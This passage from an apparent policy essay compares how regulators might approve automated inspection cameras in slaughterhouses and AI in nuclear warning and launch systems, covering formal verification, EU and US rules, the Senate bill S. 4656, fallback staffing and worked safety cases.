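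A weak link is harder to copy in a neural network because nobody knows in advance how unfamiliar an image must be before the network makes a mistake, whereas engineers know the temperature at which a particular metal melts. The network may also give a confident answer when it is wrong. Developers can add a separate check that shuts the program off when the data look unusual, but that check can fail too.

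Shutting a machine off is also safe only in some jobs. A warhead that can no longer explode is safe, and stopping a slaughter line reduces the plant's output somewhat. But a warning system that stops working during an attack has failed at its main task, so it should pass the raw data to officers instead of shutting off.

Independent failure is the assumption least likely to carry over. Butler and Finelli accept it for hardware in separate casings with separate power supplies, but not for separately written programs. Learned models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. A radar and an infrared satellite are more likely to fail independently, provided that the same AI doesn't interpret both.

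The Department of Defense distinguishes a weapon's reliability, meaning whether it works, from its safety, meaning what happens when something fails. A more accurate AI is more reliable, but the warhead principles would protect people from its remaining errors only if engineers applied those principles to the equipment around the AI.

### What a mathematical proof adds

Tests sample a program's behaviour, while a proof can cover all of it. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what a program must or must not do, then proves that the code meets these requirements for every permitted input. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

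Formal software verification used to take experts years, but AI has made it much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

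According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built on these libraries will finish without crashing or misusing memory, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have covered them all. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system.

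In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problems yet. The new proofs provide much of that assurance for properties such as not crashing. Littlewood and Strigini's other objection still applies, because a proof is about a formal description of a machine and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

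Engineers could try to prove that test data can never reach a live display, which might have prevented the false nuclear alarm of November 1979. They could also prove that launch software never acts without two valid codes, or that a slaughterhouse line stops whenever the camera sends no result. But a proof about the code would not have prevented the false alarms of June 1980 if a faulty chip caused them, because such a proof holds only if the chips work.

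Nobody can prove that a sensor reading means an attack, because that would require an exact definition of how every attack, and everything else, appears in sensor data. No such definition exists, just as no formula separates faeces from every other brown smear on a carcass. Engineers could write a simpler rule, such as reporting an attack when the data show more than 100 missiles, and prove that the code follows it, but that code would still have reported an attack when given the test data of November 1979.

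## What should an approval process require before a function is handed over?

An approval process should require written limits on what the machine may do, tests by someone who neither built nor bought it, trained people who can resume the work, and conditions for ending the approval. No rule or proposal in either field requires all of this. A slaughterhouse could gather the evidence needed to approve a camera that inspects carcasses, but some of the evidence needed to approve automatic nuclear launch can't be obtained. Under full automation, no one could stop a launch in time.

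### Cameras in slaughterhouses

Alban and colleagues, the developers and researchers behind the Danish pig camera, suggest that developers validate a camera, for example with latent class modelling, show that its results are acceptable compared with present inspection, and publish them in a peer-reviewed journal. Pilot projects or national adoption would follow. Alban and colleagues wrote in a 2026 article that European rules already permit pilots with new inspection technology.

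The path doesn't specify a number for "acceptable", which official decides, or how an approval would end. Peer reviewers can find mistakes in the statistics, but they don't visit the plant or retest the camera.

Representatives of the member states have approved the European Commission's draft rule on cameras, and the EU published the approved draft on 13 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Tilrettelegging for inspeksjoner i slakterier med lav kapasitet og viltbearbeidingsanlegg* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation. The Commission still has to adopt the rule before it becomes law.

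The European Commission's earlier version relied on the plant to validate its own camera, with no minimum accuracy and no requirement for an independent test. At Y-12, the government's reliance on companies to assess their own work contributed to a security failure. The Commission's earlier version also had no procedure for withdrawing approval. The authorities "may" use the camera's data, so they could presumably stop, but nothing would oblige them to stop if the camera became less accurate.

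A companion draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/624* (2026), has a better fallback. It would let an official auxiliary, a trained assistant to the veterinarian, inspect animals and carcasses at a small slaughterhouse and consult the veterinarian by video about anything suspicious. A veterinarian who still had doubts would have to come in person. Before allowing this, the authorities would have to validate the video procedure for each species as equivalent to a veterinarian's own inspection.

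European veterinarians thought this gave the auxiliary too much responsibility. The Commission then agreed that the veterinarian would supervise remotely throughout, according to *Remote controls in slaughterhouses*, an article from UEVP, an association of practising veterinarians. The veterinarians also asked for on-site inspection whenever the technology fails, and for restrictions at plants with a history of serious violations.

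A small Danish trial supports both the fallback and the request about technical failures. Poulsen, Alban and Dresling (2025), in *Pilot study of online ante-mortem inspection for emergency slaughtered cattle in Denmark*, compared video inspection of injured cattle with a visit to the farm. They had to discard 12 of 55 recordings because of technical problems such as missing sound or blurred pictures. In the 38 cases they analysed, the veterinarian reached the same decision by video and in person 34 times (89%). A regulator who looked only at that rate would not have noticed that the veterinarian had passed on video one of the only three animals that the visits identified as unfit for slaughter.

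In the United States, a company that wants to introduce new slaughter technology notifies FSIS. The agency considers whether the technology could affect food safety, the inspectors' safety or their work, and may ask for a trial in a plant before it says it has no objection. Through this review, FSIS can let a plant use a camera alongside inspectors but not in place of them, because the statute requires inspectors to examine the carcasses.

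### Military AI and the nuclear gap

Nuclear surety has the strictest software checks. The Air Force has to certify software that could affect a nuclear weapon's critical functions, such as arming or launch. Analysts independent of the developer examine the code for ways it could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. They can trace what each instruction in an ordinary program does, but they would learn much less from examining a neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

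The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons in general is Directive 3000.09. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act, explain that three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before forces use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, including the reason and the expected duration. It doesn't require another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

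The directive may already have changed, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, or by early September. Drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act would also change the policy, and the Senate's version sets much more detailed standards than the House's.

A nuclear warning program would probably fall outside the directive, because it reports an attack but doesn't select and engage targets. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An approval therefore has to list the actions a particular machine may take, rather than rely on a label such as "semi-autonomous".

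Section 1533 of the same act covers military AI more broadly. It requires the Pentagon to create a team that will set standards for performance, testing, security and ethics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section is in force, but the standards aren't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

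The mandatory assessment applies to "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer. A warning program that only a few dozen officers used could escape assessment, although its mistakes might matter far more than an office chatbot's. Section 1512 has no user threshold and requires a security policy for all military AI, covering dangers such as corrupted training data and unauthorised access.

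The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that five defence and energy bodies write a common method for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear systems. The Pentagon's AI office and US Strategic Command would then carry out the assessments. Strategic Command knows the operations best, but it would be judging tools it wanted to use, so an outside body should have the final word on the results.

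The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold comprehensive, independent and periodic "fail-safe reviews" of how its weapons might be used by accident or without authorization. These reviews would also cover AI in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, which can indirectly influence nuclear decisions. Periodic reviews are a good way to find such influences, but someone still needs the power to switch off a faulty program between reviews.

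### The Senate's eight requirements

The most complete proposal is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The published text records no later action.

Under the bill, forces could not begin using a "high-consequence" AI application until a very senior official, at least an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had approved it in writing. The official would have to make sure that the Pentagon had completed eight things, "as appropriate to the application":

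1. realistic testing, including against an adversary where feasible
2. a legal and policy review
3. a record of the intended uses, known limits and ways the system can fail
4. procedures for operators to override it or turn it off
5. fallback procedures in case it fails
6. logs that investigators can use
7. continuous monitoring after deployment
8. training and instructions for its users

Each application would also need an identified person, or chain of people, accountable for it. They would need training, a way to report doubts, and the "authority and practical ability" to pause or shut down the system. Practical ability matters because the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet had the authority to hold fire but little information and one minute to decide. The bill would give the accountable people the information behind important outputs only "to the extent technically feasible", which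 is a large exception for neural networks.

Section 6 would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but section 3 also lists these uses among the applications that need approval. The ban would presumably prevail, since an official can't approve a use that a statute forbids.

Neither section mentions attack warning. The Secretary of Defense could classify a warning program as high-consequence, and some programs might qualify because they support lethal targeting. But a program that only judged whether an attack was under way might not have to meet any of the eight requirements. So although the bill would ban a machine from launching missiles, it doesn't clearly require anyone to test a machine whose warning could lead the President to consider a launch.

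The bill's best provision for withdrawing approval applies to other autonomous weapons. Congress could authorise a particular weapon that the bill would otherwise ban, but the authorisation would expire after three years. To renew it, the Secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits. An expiry date puts the burden on the user to show that the machine still works, rather than on critics to show that it doesn't. Food authorities could also set expiry dates when they approve inspection cameras.

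### Why the general AI rules help little

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject their output and stop them. But the article doesn't apply to nuclear command, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It probably doesn't apply to a camera that only flags carcasses either, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include meat inspection.

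The timetable has also slipped. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but that July the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is in force. A Council of the EU text lists slow progress in setting up national enforcement systems as one reason. The Commission had proposed delaying the duties until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

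American civilian agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, have someone outside the project review the risks, monitor the results, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements. The agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

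A government camera that largely decided which carcasses pass inspection would very likely count as high-impact AI under the memorandum. A camera owned by the plant might not, because the memorandum governs what agencies use. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, so it doesn't cover nuclear warning.

### What the instruments leave out

The table compares the main rules and proposals written for AI or autonomous systems. "Partly" means a rule or proposal covers some of the requirement or leaves the details to someone else. Section 1533 is left out because its standards don't exist yet.

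| Instrument | Defined scope | Independent testing | Adversarial testing | Fallback staffing | Logging | Monitoring | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish researchers' path | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU camera draft, early 2026 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09, before any 2026 update | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
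| S. 4656 (bill) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists (proposal) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (proposal) | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US budget office, high-impact AI | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

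None of them fully requires independent testing or fallback staffing. S. 4656 calls for fallback procedures, but these are useless without people who can carry them out. The EU camera draft is rated "partly" only because inspectors would still have to do their own inspections.

Fallback staffing also makes it possible to withdraw automation. Suppose cameras allowed a country to keep only 200 line inspectors for 1,000 plants. That might be plenty if a few cameras broke down each week. But if officials discovered a fault in software that every plant used, they would need to switch off all the cameras at once, which would leave 800 plants without an inspector. They would be under great pressure to leave the faulty cameras running instead. The agency couldn't quickly hire enough inspectors to fill the gap, because new inspectors need training.

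The reserve therefore has to be large enough to cover a failure of the whole system at once, unless the country is prepared to stop slaughter for a while. It could accept the risk of a stoppage at some plants, but it should decide that before it dismisses the inspectors.

### A safety case for a carcass camera

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller, testable claims, which makes it easier to see which part of the argument lacks evidence.

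Suppose the law allowed a pig plant to use the Danish camera instead of inspectors for one task, finding faeces on carcasses. An inspector would still examine each flagged carcass and decide what to do with it, and other inspectors would keep looking for disease. The main claim would be that this arrangement leaves the meat no dirtier than current inspection does, at this plant and at line speeds of up to 428 carcasses an hour.

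A narrow claim like this suits the technology. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods* finds cameras most promising when they support a clearly bounded decision, such as where an inspector should look.

| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far | Reason to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera finds soiled carcasses at least as well as inspectors, within two percentage points | A trial at this plant in each season | One Danish plant in 2024, where the camera probably did better | A repeat trial can't rule out a larger shortfall |
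| Inspectors can keep up with the flags | A count of flags at the busiest times | Rough estimates from the Danish results | Flagged carcasses leave without a check |
| Flagged carcasses leave clean | Checks on a sample after trimming | The Danish study did not measure this | Too many are still dirty |
| Staff quickly notice if the camera gets worse | Hidden tests during every shift | None yet | The camera fails a hidden test |
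| Inspectors can take over | Unannounced drills with the camera off | None yet | Too few trained inspectors are available |

The Danish figures suggest the flags would be manageable. If between 2% and 15% of carcasses were contaminated, the camera would flag about 12 to 28 an hour, or one every two to five minutes.

Whether flagging would make the meat cleaner is less certain. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Computer Vision for Food Inspection*, an October 2026 review, concludes that high accuracy doesn't establish food safety by itself and that developers must also verify the action that follows.

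The hidden tests need an exact rule, or managers will argue about every bad result. Suppose that the camera found 90% of a set of plainly visible smears when the plant installed it. In every shift, an inspector sends 20 condemned carcasses with similar smears past the camera. If the camera finds fewer than 15, the plant suspends it and inspectors take over. The rule would work as follows:

| Share of the smears the camera now finds | Chance that it fails the test in one shift |
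|---|---|
| 90%, as when installed | 1% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 98% |

A camera that still worked properly would fail the test by chance about once in 90 shifts, which is tolerable. One whose detection rate had fallen to 70% would have a 93% chance of failing at least once within three shifts. But these tests cover only obvious smears, so the plant would still need the seasonal trials to find out whether the camera had become worse at detecting small ones.

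The camera's approval should be easy to suspend and harder to restore. The official veterinarian at the plant should be able to switch the camera off at once without asking the plant's managers. A named official at the food authority would then investigate and either restore the approval or withdraw it. A new version of the software would need a new trial, and the approval would expire after a fixed period even if nothing had gone wrong.

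The authority should also pay an independent laboratory to run the trials and choose the hidden carcasses. The plant and the developer want the camera to pass, and the plant would benefit from knowing which carcasses were tests.

### The same outline for automatic launch

Suppose a government wanted approval for a system that would launch nuclear missiles by itself after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The government's main claim would be that the system launches if such an attack happens and practically never otherwise.

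| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | Can anyone obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software follows its written rules | A mathematical proof | Yes, provided that the chips work |
| It stays inactive until an authorised person switches it on | A proof, plus inspection of the hardware | Largely |
| It launches by mistake less than once in a million years | About three million years without a false launch | No |
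| It recognises a real attack | Tests on real attacks | No, only on simulated ones |
| An enemy can't trick it into launching | Proof that no such trick exists | No, because simulated attacks find only some weaknesses |
| Somebody can stop it if it is wrong | An off switch and time to use it | No, because the system would then not be fully automated |

The claims about the software are the easiest to support, but they say nothing about whether its written rules correctly identify an attack.

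A government could improve the evidence about false launches by running the system for years while disconnected from the missiles and recording when it would have fired. This is worth doing for any warning software. But ten years without a mistake would show only that false launches happen less often than about once every three years.

Monitoring also loses most of its value once the missiles are connected to the launch system. If a carcass camera keeps missing small smears, officials can withdraw it after hundreds of errors. They could not wait for a pattern of mistaken launches, because the first clear sign of a fault might be a nuclear strike. They could still watch for smaller signs, such as a broken sensor.

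The last claim in the table fails for a different reason, because no amount of testing could supply the missing evidence. The government could keep an officer in a bunker with the power to refuse to launch, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. The machine would then no longer launch by itself, and the safety case would depend on whether the officer had enough time and independent information to decide.
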